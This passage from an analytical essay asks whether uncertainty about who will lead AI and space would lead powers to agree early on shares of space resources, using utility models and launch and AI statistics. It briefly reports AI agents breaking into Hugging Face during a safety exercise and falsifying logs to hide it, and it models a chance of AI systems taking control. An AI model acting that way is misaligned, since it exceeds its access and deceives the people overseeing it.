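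Attitudes to risk can also depend on what people regard as already theirs. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that 80% of respondents preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the gains became losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. A government that expects to be the leading power may see an equal share as a loss and so take the gamble that Moorhouse expects it to refuse.

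Ideals could also make a leader less averse to risk. As Moorhouse acknowledges in his essay for Forethought, people with impartial moral aims may value resources closer to linearly. A second galaxy is of little use to someone who wants a palace, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may value it as much as the first. That person would then have no reason to prefer one galaxy for certain to an even chance of getting both or neither.

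### Rivals who want to come first

In Moorhouse's model, each power cares only about how much it gets. Real rivals also compare themselves with each other. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed that a state values a deal less when its partner gains more than it does. He wrote this as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the gap matters to the state.

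Suppose payoffs are amounts of resources and two rivals divide a fixed total T. Then W = T − V, so U = (1 + 2k)V − kT. U rises in a straight line with the state's own share, so the state behaves like one with linear utility. Two such rivals gain nothing from a deal, whatever the odds.

Some rivals may care only about who is ahead. Suppose each values finishing ahead at 1, a tie at 0.6, and finishing behind at 0. No unequal division can help them both, since whichever gets the smaller share would rather compete. They can agree only on exact parity, and only while neither has more than a 60% chance of winning. So unlike the log-utility powers, these rivals have to sign while the race is close.

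Even evenly matched rivals may refuse an equal split if military power grows faster than resources. In the comments on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum summary of Moorhouse's essay, one reader thought this more likely than not in the deep future. The reader was arguing that the United States and China should merge their aims so that they could face any alien civilisation together. But the same assumption would also encourage the two states to gamble on defeating each other instead of sharing. If power grew with the square of resources, half the resources would give only a quarter of the power, so a state that wanted power for its own sake would reject an equal split if its chance of winning exceeded 25%.

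A state that mainly fears domination would choose very differently. Suppose it cares only about security, and 30% of all resources is enough to deter any attack. An equal share would make it completely secure, while racing would do so only if it won. Two such states would accept equal shares unless one were certain to win. Whether a government wants supremacy or only safety may therefore matter more than whether its chance of winning is 50% or 80%, and its rival may struggle to tell which it wants.

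Rivals who don't dislike risk may still want a deal if racing is wasteful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a smaller share of a much larger total could be worth more than what either the United States or China could expect to win by competing. If a race would destroy a tenth of the resources, two powers with linear utility could agree not to race and divide the tenth they saved. This surplus would be the same whether the odds were even or one power was a 99% favourite, so they would have a reason to agree before wasting anything, whether or not they knew who was ahead. A power that cared only about finishing first would gain nothing from the larger total.

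## The objection that the likely leaders are already known

In Moorhouse's model, the gain from an early deal nearly vanishes once one side is almost certain to win. A critic can therefore accept the model and still reject its conclusion by arguing that everyone can already see who will lead. RAND's commentators wrote in 2022 that nobody knew who would win at asteroid mining, but figures from late 2026 make that claim harder to defend.

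### Who leads in late 2026

American rockets carry most of the payload mass launched into space. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, gives a partial count for 2026 in which the United States launched 1,811 of 2,121 tonnes, or about 85%. China launched 10%, Russia 3% and Europe less than 1%.

SpaceX is responsible for most of the American lead. It told investors in its 2026 prospectus that it had launched more than 80% of all mass to orbit in every year since 2023, as Fortune (2026) reported. In mid-October its share for the year was still about 80%, or nearly 2,000 of 2,400 tonnes, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site.

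SpaceX also develops AI models through its subsidiary xAI, the maker of Grok, and Fortune describes its AI training cluster as the world's largest. Its head, Elon Musk, wants to build Starmind, a network of orbiting AI data centres with up to a million spacecraft, according to iXBT's *Falcon 9 уходит, а Starship пока не набрала обороты* (2026). If he does, one company could own the rockets, the AI models and the first large industry in orbit.

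The United States also has most of the known computing power for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found about 75% of the performance in its dataset there and 15% in China. The data end in March 2025 and cover only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the true shares could be rather different.

American companies also build the best models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Emberson (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Have Lagged the US Frontier by 7 Months on Average Since 2023*, found that every model at the top of that index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were always at least four months behind.

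Some writers who favour early action accept parts of the objection. Moorhouse concedes in the appendix to his Forethought essay that the parties face "a partial veil, not a complete one". Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, argues in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that some advantages could become permanent before or during the arrival of transformative AI. Stone's examples include physical access to asteroids, propellant depots, the lunar poles and launch capacity. If so, the country that already has the rockets may have largely won the contest for space resources before negotiations begin.

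In the strongest version of the objection, the American chance of leading is 95% or 99%. At 99%, the model's surplus is less than a tenth of the total, and an American government would gain little from years of talks.

### Whether a lead today predicts a lead later

Mass to orbit exaggerates the American advantage, because much of it consists of SpaceX launching its own internet satellites. US providers made 193 orbital launches in 2025 and China made 93, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. But 122 of the American launches carried Starlink satellites, as Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026) noted. Without them, the United States made 71 launches, fewer than China. (China was also putting up internet satellites of its own, so this comparison is a little unfair to the United States.)

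In November 2026, the United States made 12 launches and China made 11, and Long March rockets flew more often than Falcon 9, according to iXBT's tally, *Россия провела три космических запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11* (2026). One month proves little, especially as SpaceX is moving its satellites from Falcon 9 to Starship, a much larger rocket still in testing. But it shows how much the American lead depends on one company's plans.

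China is far behind the United States in reusing rockets. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015. China first recovered one in 2026, when it caught a Long March 10B stage in a net at sea, the OECD reports. This decade-long gap is far larger than any between the two countries' AI models, and it is the best evidence that the leader in space is already known.

Still, SpaceX also took about ten years to go from a minor company to a dominant one. Falcon 9 flew three times in 2013 and 165 times in 2025. As recently as 2018, China launched more rockets to orbit than the United States. Anyone who had projected forward from the 2013 launch figures would have missed SpaceX's rise.

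A country may not need most of the world's launch capacity anyway. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), a NASA study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, outlines a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. Each tonne delivered to the Moon requires several tonnes in Earth orbit, but China could probably launch such a seed within a few years at its present rate. Nobody has built such a factory, but if AI makes one possible, the country with the second-largest launch capacity could start an industry that soon outweighs everything the leading country has put into orbit.

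A lead in AI also covers only the first of several steps. Better models would have to design machines, factories build them, and rockets carry them. China is stronger in manufacturing. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, against about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025*. A country with slightly worse AI and many more factories could expand faster.

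In Stone's more dramatic version of this argument, a weaker power could overtake the leader by starting a Dyson swarm while its rivals compete on Earth, since no economy on Earth could match the energy from a swarm. The weaker power would probably need mining and manufacturing already under way in space, rivals with no resources to spare, or a willingness to invest on a scale that others would think ridiculous. It might also build slowly and secretly until the swarm was too large to ignore. China is more likely to meet one of these conditions than, say, Brazil. Stone thinks that even the owner of a swarm could lose to a rival on Earth with a large enough advantage in intelligence.

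### How quickly the lead in AI changes

Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 changes of leader on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A company that leads today can hardly be confident that it will lead when transformative AI arrives.

We can learn much less about countries from these changes in the lead. Until at least the end of 2025, the lead always moved from one American model to another. The same evidence can therefore show both that no company knows whether it will win and that the United States has good reason to expect an American company to win.

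Followers do catch up quickly. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are four months behind the best models. Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open models. A country without a leading AI company can use systems nearly as good as the best ones if it has the computers to run them.

But a lag of a few months, which looks trivial today, could matter far more during an intelligence explosion. At the growth rates that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated for AI research, 25-fold a year or fivefold in their conservative scenario, a follower that stayed four months behind would have between about a third and three-fifths of the leader's research effort. A follower seven months behind would have between 15% and 39%. It is unclear whether the leader could turn such a lead into a decisive strategic advantage.

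Most forecasts of the eventual winner cover either AI or launch, not both. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then softened this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". He had a commercial interest in persuading Washington to let Nvidia sell more chips in China. In *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, an American company stays ahead of a Chinese rival that steals its model. The scenario describes one plausible course of events and does not estimate each country's odds of winning.

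Musk predicted in 2025 that SpaceX would carry perhaps 98% of the world's payload to orbit in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. He was describing his own company, and its share in 2026 was still closer to 80%.

Suppose, as a guess, that the United States has an 80% chance of winning in AI, an 85% chance of going on to lead in space if it wins, and a 25% chance of leading in space if it loses. Its overall chance of leading in space is then 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 73%. Someone who is quite confident about each step should therefore be less confident about the final result.

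### How uncertain each group's prospects are

Rival firms, the two great powers and the rest of the world have very different chances of leading an AI-driven expansion into space. The ranges below are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Group | Rough chance of leading | How much its members have to insure against |
|---|---|---|
| Rival firms | No firm above about 40% | A great deal, since most will lose |
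| United States | 65–85% | A substantial chance of coming second |
| China | 15–30% | A likely defeat |
| Any other country | 1% or less | Almost certain exclusion |

The firms come closest to the ignorance that the argument requires. If four firms had equal chances of winning and log utility, each would accept a guaranteed share as small as 10 of the model's 10,000 units instead of racing. SpaceX is the most likely favourite because only it combines a leading position in launch with a large AI business. But its AI unit brought in only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, including revenue from the social network X, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). A firm that wins in AI could also buy its launches. Amazon has bought flights on SpaceX's Falcon 9 for satellites that compete with Starlink.

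But firms would find it hard to make such a deal legally, because American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to divide a market as one of the clearest offences. Firms could more safely pledge part of their winnings to the public, as under the windfall clause, but that would not compensate the firms that lost.

For the United States and China, the objection succeeds only in part. The evidence makes an equal division less likely, but the two countries still have reason to agree on some division. If the United States has a 75% chance of winning, China has less to offer than it would at even odds. But with log utility, the surplus is still 90% of the total, and the United States would accept half, as it would at any chance below about 92%. If it were less risk-averse, with square-root utility, it would insist on at least 57%.

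Governments other than those of the United States and China have much less chance of leading. The two countries made 88% of all orbital launches in 2025, according to Spider's Web's *Loty na orbitę to już codzienność, padł kolejny rekord* (2026). All other countries, where nearly four-fifths of the world's people live, made the remaining 12%. Their governments know roughly where they will rank, so the objection is almost entirely correct for them.

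### Countries with almost no chance of leading

The model gives China a large share but most countries almost nothing. A country with a 1% chance of winning would accept anything above about 1.1 of the 10,000 units, barely more than the one unit it would keep if it lost. Suppose India has that 1% chance. Dividing the units by population would give it about 1,800, but a leader that could set the terms would have no selfish reason to offer it more than a tiny fraction of that.

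Risk aversion makes two strong rivals generous towards each other, but it worsens the position of a weak country such as India. If India valued every unit equally, its 1% chance would be worth about 101 units, and it could reasonably refuse less. Because it strongly wants to avoid being left with nothing, it will settle for about one unit.

The 1.1 units are a minimum, and India might bargain for more. A leader with the other 99% would give up as much as 880 units to remove a real 1% risk of losing everything. If the two divided the surplus equally, India would receive about 440 units, or 4.4% of the total. That is 400 times the minimum, but only a quarter of India's share by population.

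India would need something to give up in exchange for those 440 units. A country with a serious space and AI programme could agree to stop it. But a small country's chance of leading may come mainly from the possibility that the United States and China ruin each other. It cannot trade that chance, and the two powers can eliminate it without the small country's consent by making peace. A deal between them would then make both far safer but leave third countries slightly worse off than the race would, at least in their prospects of leading.

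The argument may therefore lead to a bargain between the contenders rather than a fair division for the world. The contenders would need some other motive for the profit-sharing with developing countries that RAND's commentators hoped for.

A country with no chance of leading could still have something the leaders need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Three of the 12 American launches in November 2026 took off from New Zealand. Such countries could ask for a share of space resources in return for continued access.

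Countries that supply the leaders with chips or chipmaking machines also have a reason to ask for a share soon. The leaders may learn to make these themselves, or AI may design substitutes, so the suppliers should bargain while their cooperation is still valuable. This reason has little to do with a veil of ignorance, since it would hold even if everyone knew which power was going to win. Most countries, however, control nothing so important and would have to rely on appeals to fairness or on bargaining together.

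### What the leaders still do not know

Defenders of the argument can reply that "the United States" is too vague an answer to the question of who will lead. Even if the United States were certain to win, no one would know which Americans would control the resources, which allies they would reward, or whether people would be in control at all.

A president who expects the United States to win the race to transformative AI cannot be sure who will be in office when it does. The governing party might accept limits on what any future government may take, because its opponents might otherwise use those resources against it. Moorhouse's essay describes one arrangement in which the government gives every citizen an equal, tradeable claim on a set of stars. Both parties could support this out of self-interest while neither knows who will govern, but it would give nothing to foreigners.

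A treaty might appeal to a worried government too, since a successor would find it harder to repeal than a law. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik found that new democracies that feared a return to dictatorship were the strongest supporters of binding obligations in the negotiations that created Europe's human rights court after the Second World War. Established democracies such as Britain, which felt secure, joined the dictatorships in opposing binding obligations. By analogy, American leaders would bind themselves to share space resources only if they seriously feared what a later American government might do with those resources.

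A country that cannot lead may still be unsure whether it will end up on the winning side. Suppose an American ally expects 100 of 10,000 units of resources if the United States wins and 1 unit if China does, and puts the American chance at 75%. With log utility, this gamble is worth the same to the ally as about 32 guaranteed units. It would therefore prefer a promise from both powers that it would get 40 units whoever won, which is only 0.4% of the total.

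The great powers may also be uncertain about who will lead, because allies can change sides. If the American lead depends on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips and foreign launch sites, Washington has a reason to promise its partners a share in advance. This extends the bargain to perhaps a dozen useful countries, but does little for a poor country that neither side is trying to win over.

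**Which firm leads.** The American government cannot assume that it would benefit if SpaceX won. In November 2026 it relied on Falcon 9 for six national-security missions. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, but a government may struggle to discipline a company that it cannot replace. Officials who worry about this have a reason to settle the public's share before any firm becomes that powerful. Other firms have a similar reason to support an early settlement, since most of them expect to lose. As with domestic politics, this would most naturally lead to a division among Americans, perhaps through taxes or licences, rather than among countries.

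**Loss of control to AI systems.** People in every country might lose control to AI systems, as happens in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, where the American lead over China turns out not to have mattered. In the model, this danger does not restore the veil, even though it puts the United States and China in the same position as everyone else.

Let r be the chance that AI systems take control and leave each power with a single unit, which has a utility of 0. An agreement between the two powers wouldn't protect either from this outcome, because the AI systems would ignore it. The United States' expected utility is (1 − r) × 4p if the powers race and (1 − r) × 3.7 if they agree to equal shares. The risk lowers both values by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which option the United States prefers.

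The result changes if an agreement makes the disaster less likely, for instance because the two powers no longer neglect safety to stay ahead. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20% in a race but only 5% under a deal. Equal shares are then worth 0.95 × 3.7, or about 3.5, to the United States. Racing would be worth only 0.80 × 4, or 3.2, even if the United States were certain to beat China, so it would accept equal shares.

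These percentages are invented, and a smaller reduction in risk would justify a smaller concession. But the reason to share here is that the two powers can reduce a danger together, not that they don't know which of them is ahead. Even a power that is certain it leads could therefore have a selfish reason to sign, as long as its rival could still make the race more dangerous.

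## The objection that negotiators do not feel the uncertainty

Uncertainty about who will lead can change what a government signs only if its negotiators take it into account. If Buchanan's voter never pictured herself in the minority, or felt certain of winning every vote, her real chance of losing would not affect her choice.

Negotiators might ignore the uncertainty about space for any of three reasons. They may not believe that AI will drive an expansion beyond Earth. They may believe it but care little about gains so far in the future. Or they may believe it, care a great deal, and feel sure that their own side will win.

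### What governments were discussing in 2026

In 2026 governments discussed space resources and AI in separate meetings, and their public statements give little sign that anyone connected the two.

The July 2025 draft that Freeland and Ahmed prepared for the UN working group on space resources lists 15 subjects that states might develop later, from licensing to liability for damage. One of them is sharing a portion of extracted resources with other states and with scientists, but the draft doesn't suggest how large a portion. It also doesn't mention fixed shares or AI.

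A few clauses do concern the more distant future. States would have to consider the interests of countries that cannot yet mine in space but may want to later. A disputed clause would also require them to avoid exhausting a site or destroying the celestial body they are mining. This clause could restrain an industry able to take whole asteroids apart, but it would not settle who owned the material. According to the Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025), delegates in 2025 widely endorsed fairness between generations in principle but disagreed about how to put it into practice.

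The group is moving slowly through the wording. In April 2026 Freeland reported that members would discuss the preamble, the definitions and the principles in that order, and would hold up to six extra meetings before the next annual session (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, transcript).

UNISPACE IV, a UN space conference planned for 2027, could in theory take up larger questions. A year earlier, the subcommittee's chair mentioned it, along with organisational business, among matters still under consultation, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*. He placed it under the agenda item on the committee's future role and working methods, which was separate from the item on space resources.

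The UN committee's other business is mostly practical. Space4Peace's *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* remarks on how "operational" the scientific subcommittee's agenda had become by 2026. At the full committee's session that June, delegates discussed the sustainability of space activities, climate, exploration and cooperation, according to WAM's *UAE reinforces its global presence to advance space sustainability* (2026). The ten principles in China's October position paper, as Global Times published it, cover topics including weapons, debris and commercial activity, but not AI.

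UN officials have at least raised the subject of settlement. Moorhouse's *Space governance*, a guide for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites a UN reform agenda according to which existing rules offer "only general guidance" on permanent settlements and resource management. But better guidance on a lunar base would be much narrower than an agreement on how to divide the solar system.

In September 2026 the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. China's State Council calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

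In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models and keep human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. A discussion of "benefits" could one day include space resources, but neither government has publicly proposed this.

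Negotiators may be silent in public for reasons other than disbelief. Diplomats work within mandates, and the UN group adopted its work plan in 2022, before most governments paid much attention to AI. Some officials may also expect an expansion but prefer not to say so. Still, if the argument is right, uncertain powers will bargain over shares, and nobody appears to be doing so.

### What disbelief does to the value of a deal

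Moorhouse's model can show how much a sceptical government would give up by ignoring the subject. He assumes the race will happen. Suppose instead that a negotiator gives it a probability of q, and that a share agreement changes nothing if no expansion happens.

If the expansion happens, an equal split gives each power a utility of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7, compared with 2 for racing at even odds. The agreement therefore adds about 1.7q to a power's expected utility. Because utility in this model is the logarithm of resources, that gain is worth as much as multiplying the power's resources in every outcome by 10^(1.7q).

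The table gives the result in percentages and adds the same calculation for a favourite with an 80% chance of winning and for its rival. These figures are not in Moorhouse's essay, but they follow from his formulas.

| Probability of the expansion | Gain from equal shares at even odds | Gain to an 80% favourite | Gain to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 119% | 26% | 280% |
| 5% | 22% | 6% | 40% |
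| 1% | 4% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Even a government that gives the expansion a 1% chance should value the agreement about as highly as a permanent 4% rise in its resources. The United States spends roughly 4% of its national income on its military. Someone who distrusts this result should probably distrust log utility or the assumption that the winner's resources would grow a thousandfold, since the result depends heavily on both.

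A government that doubts the expansion will happen also has no reason to refuse an agreement to share the proceeds, since it would owe nothing if the expansion never came. But it has little reason to spend years negotiating one.

A power may refuse if the agreement requires a sacrifice today. Suppose that signing meant slowing its own AI or space programme, and that it would lose 5% of its resources as a result, whatever happened later. A power with an even chance of winning would sign only if it thought the probability of the expansion was above about 1.3%. For a power with an 80% chance of winning, the threshold would be 4.5%.

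People often treat small probabilities as if they were zero. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found in *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978) that many American homeowners in flood zones had not bought flood insurance, although the federal government heavily subsidised it. Many had not thought about the risk enough to compare the premium with the possible loss. Governments employ people to make such comparisons, but someone has to request them.

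Trouble could also arise if only one side is sceptical. Suppose a country already has a guaranteed half of off-world resources but thinks the expansion has only a 1% chance of happening. Under the log model, it would sell its entire claim for a permanent rise of about 9% in its resources. A rival that expected the expansion would gladly pay that. The deal would be early and voluntary, but the sceptical country would have traded away most of its potential future resources, much as poor Russians did with their vouchers.

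### Promises about a distant future

Negotiators who expect an expansion may still think it is too far off to matter. Moorhouse argues in his guide for 80,000 Hours that this could make agreement easier. Any particular nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive to a given date, so nations should discount distant gains more steeply than humanity should. When a question matters only in the very long run, a government can show that it is cooperative, while giving up little, by voting for whatever is best for others.

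By this reasoning, states might agree more easily on who may claim other star systems than on asteroid mining or debris near Earth. Moorhouse himself doubts that this pattern is obvious in practice.

His argument relies on states caring little about distant stars, whereas the veil argument relies on their not knowing who will win. If a reliable oracle told a state that it would win, the state would leave the talks if it had been seeking insurance, but would still sign if it had never thought distant stars were worth much.

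One advantage of indifference over ignorance is that it could lead contenders to share more widely. Two contenders who insure themselves against losing to each other have no selfish reason to include a country such as India. But contenders who care little about the resources might agree to divide them by population, since they would give up almost nothing they value and might win some votes at the UN.

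This argument is weaker if expansion into space comes soon. A state with a 1% chance of ceasing to exist each year has an 82% chance of surviving for 20 years, 37% for a century and less than 1% for five centuries. If AI brings the expansion within two decades, the state has no good reason to discount it steeply. If the expansion is centuries away, the state can promise freely, but there is no hurry to obtain the promise.

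Defenders can avoid this problem only for resources that stay distant even if the expansion starts soon. Probes might leave for other galaxies this century but take millions of years to arrive, and a finance minister will not care who owns those galaxies. Officials can be short-sighted about nearer things too. A president who expects to leave office in two years, for example, may enjoy signing an agreement and leave its burdens to a successor.

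A promise that governments make out of indifference may not last once they start to care. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments banned the dropping of explosives from balloons. An American delegate, William Crozier, persuaded them to limit the ban to five years. Nobody could aim a bomb from a balloon at the time, but he thought that later aircraft might be accurate enough to shorten wars. By the second conference, in 1907, aeroplanes and airships were flying, and France, Germany and Russia declined to sign the renewal. They broke no promise, since the first ban had expired, but they would not give up bombing from the air again once it had become useful.

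The Outer Space Treaty lets any party leave with a year's notice, and a share agreement with the same clause would be just as easy to abandon. Negotiators could omit the clause or add automatic enforcement, but then governments would have more to lose by signing and would examine the terms as carefully as they would any other serious commitment.

Early rules sometimes last. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the US Constitution, which has survived while the country's population has grown more than a hundredfold. A rule can become harder to change when companies invest in reliance on it, or when nobody can agree on a replacement. But the Constitution is a rare case. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions have lasted 19 years on average. Moorhouse warns that later decisions could cancel out the effects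 of early work on space, especially if transformative AI changes the political order first.

A promise that requires little sacrifice when it is made would therefore be most useful as a starting point. If the United States and China endorsed equal access to other star systems in 2027, and whichever was ahead in 2045 wanted everything, it would at least have to repudiate its own position in public. Doing so might embarrass it or strengthen opponents at home, but the promise would not compensate it for giving up a galaxy it had come to want.

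### Two rivals who both expect to win

Governments that take the prize seriously could still fail to agree because each is too confident of winning. Moorhouse's model assumes that the two powers agree on the odds. If each instead thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, their estimates add up to 180%, and together they may demand more than there is to share.

Whether this prevents a deal depends on how much the rivals dislike risk. The next table uses the model's prizes of 10,000 units for the winner and 1 for the loser, and assumes that both rivals are equally confident.

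| Chance each gives itself | Least each accepts, log utility | Surplus | Least each accepts, square-root utility | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 98% | 2,550 | 49% |
| 70% | 631 | 87% | 4,942 | 1% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 20% | 8,118 | None |
| 95% | 6,310 | None | 9,034 | None |

With log utility, two rivals who are each 90% sure of winning would both still accept half, because each estimates that racing is worth 3.6 to it and half the total is worth 3.7. With square-root utility, each would insist on more than four-fifths, so no division could satisfy both.

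Overconfidence on one side can be enough to prevent a deal. If the United States put its chance of winning at 90% and China put its own at 50%, there would again be no possible deal under square-root utility. If China's estimate fell to 40%, a deal would produce a surplus of about 2%, which a minor dispute could eliminate.

Political scientists have studied this problem as a cause of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon reasoned that because fighting destroys things both sides value, some settlement should always suit them better. He argued that even if both sides expected to win, their disagreement still needs explaining, since two rational governments with the same information should reach similar estimates, and governments with different information could share it. They often don't, because each has private knowledge of its own strength and a reason to exaggerate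 it. Before the war of 1904, for instance, Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about an even chance of winning, while Russian leaders were almost certain that Japan would lose.

Secrecy could cause the same trouble between AI powers. A government could prove how good its unreleased models are by showing them to its rival, but this might help the rival copy them. If it only claimed to be ahead, the rival would have little reason to believe it.

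Theorists disagree about whether rational optimism on both sides can explain war. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that it cannot, as long as either side can choose peace. If a rival is also eager to fight, that suggests it knows something worrying, and a rational government should become less confident. Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that this result depends on an unusual model of negotiation. They argued that mutual optimism can lead to war in a more standard model, where one side makes an offer that the other may reject.

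People may also be overconfident for no good reason. Dominic Johnson argued in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that humans evolved to overrate themselves because confidence helps in a fight and can bluff an opponent. He found this overconfidence in the decisions that led to the First World War and the Vietnam War, and less of it in the Munich and Cuban missile crises, which ended peacefully. The cases fit his theory, but he chose them knowing how they had ended.

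Later studies give firmer evidence. For *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Johnson and colleagues had volunteers play leaders in a computer wargame. Players generally expected to do better than they did, and the most overconfident were more likely to attack. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied real states in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). A country with a secret ally is stronger than its enemies realise, so Bas and Schub used secret alliances to identify rivals that both had grounds for optimism. They found that such rivals were more prone to conflict.

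Jeffrey Friedman tested nearly 2,000 national security officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). When they judged a statement about world affairs to be 90% likely, it was true less than 60% of the time. National pride might make officials even more overconfident when they estimate their own country's chance of winning something, which the study did not ask them to do. But a couple of minutes of training improved their judgements, which suggests that a government that wanted to could correct part of the problem with little effort.

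It is unclear whether American and Chinese leaders are this confident about AI. VOA reported that McGuire told a panel the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Believing one can catch up is weaker than being 90% sure of winning. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Both governments might take this position because they expect to win, or because each fears that any limit would help the other.

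Rivals can also be too pessimistic. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States had more. If each of two powers puts its own chance of winning at 40%, each demands less, and with square-root utility the surplus rises to 67% of the total. Generals and AI companies that want more money have an incentive to spread such fear, but it may also lead governments to race faster instead of negotiating.

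Confidence on both sides weakens the case for haste. Moorhouse's proof that the surplus should shrink over time assumes both powers expect the same news. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects events to prove it right. Suppose they divide the surplus equally. Each would receive 5,000 units today, but each expects to receive about 6,989 once its rival accepts its estimate. Muhamet Yildiz found in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004) that excessive optimism need not delay agreement by itself, but can cause long delays when each side expects the other to learn from experience.

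### Whether belief would come too late

Even governments that are neither indifferent nor overconfident may start bargaining too late, because the evidence that convinces them to bargain may also show who is ahead. A working self-copying factory on the Moon would do both. The outcome would be most uncertain before such a factory existed, but negotiators would also feel that uncertainty least then.

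How serious this is depends on what else negotiators learn from the event that convinces them. Suppose two powers with log utility start at even odds and give the expansion a 1% chance, so equal shares are worth a 4% gain in resources to each. Then an event raises their estimate of the chance of expansion to 50%.

If the odds stay even, equal shares become worth as much as a sevenfold increase in resources. If the same event makes one power a 90% favourite, equal shares are still worth as much to it as a 12% increase in resources, three times as much as before, because it cares much more about the result even though it is less uncertain about who will win. If its chance of winning were 95%, or above about 70% with square-root utility, it would hold out for more than half.

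Some events could alarm governments without revealing who will win in space. VOA reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. The incident showed that AI agents could cause serious trouble across borders, but it was much weaker evidence about whether the United States or China would eventually mine the asteroids. A dangerous accident is therefore a better prompt for talks than a triumph by one side, though governments will naturally talk about accidents, as Washington and Beijing are now doing.

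An advance in AI research would reveal more about who is ahead, but perhaps not enough to end the bargaining. If one company automated AI research and a foreign rival seemed likely to follow within months, both governments would have reason to take space expansion seriously while it was still unclear who would win. In his essay for Forethought, Moorhouse thinks actors will probably want deals early in an intelligence explosion, before they have resolved the main uncertainties.

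Governments could also use forecasts to try to convince themselves before anything happens. A forecast can raise their estimate of the expansion without favouring either side if it is about the technology and not the contestants. For example, a joint panel of American and Chinese scientists could estimate how soon robots might build factories in space and publish the signs each side would expect to see first. But forecasts about AI differ by decades, and a government that dislikes the conclusion can easily find an expert who disagrees.

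Simulations may make a possibility feel more real than a forecast does. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which participants act as states and companies developing advanced AI. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. An official who has played the losing side may find a 20% chance of defeat harder to dismiss. The facilitators' observations don't show whether she would negotiate differently in her real job, where her career depends on her country's success.

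Two sides can reach agreement quickly once both are frightened. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had discussed a nuclear test ban for years without success. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to war, they agreed on a partial ban in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow the following July. The crisis had made the danger vivid without ending the rivalry. They also had draft texts and a clear idea of what each would accept from the earlier discussions.

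A share agreement has had no such preparation, and the time available could be much shorter. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, a period as long as the nine months between the Cuban crisis and the Moscow talks would bring more than seven years of progress at the normal rate. If two powers began drafting only after they were convinced, they might know who had won before they agreed on a definition of "space resources".

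## Does not knowing one's future position help parties agree? Theory and experiments

Defenders and critics of the argument disagree about how uncertain governments are, but both assume that negotiators who feel uncertain reach agreement more easily. Laboratory experiments mostly support that assumption. Theoretical support is weaker, because small changes in a model's set-up can reverse the result.

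### Lasting rules and hard bargaining

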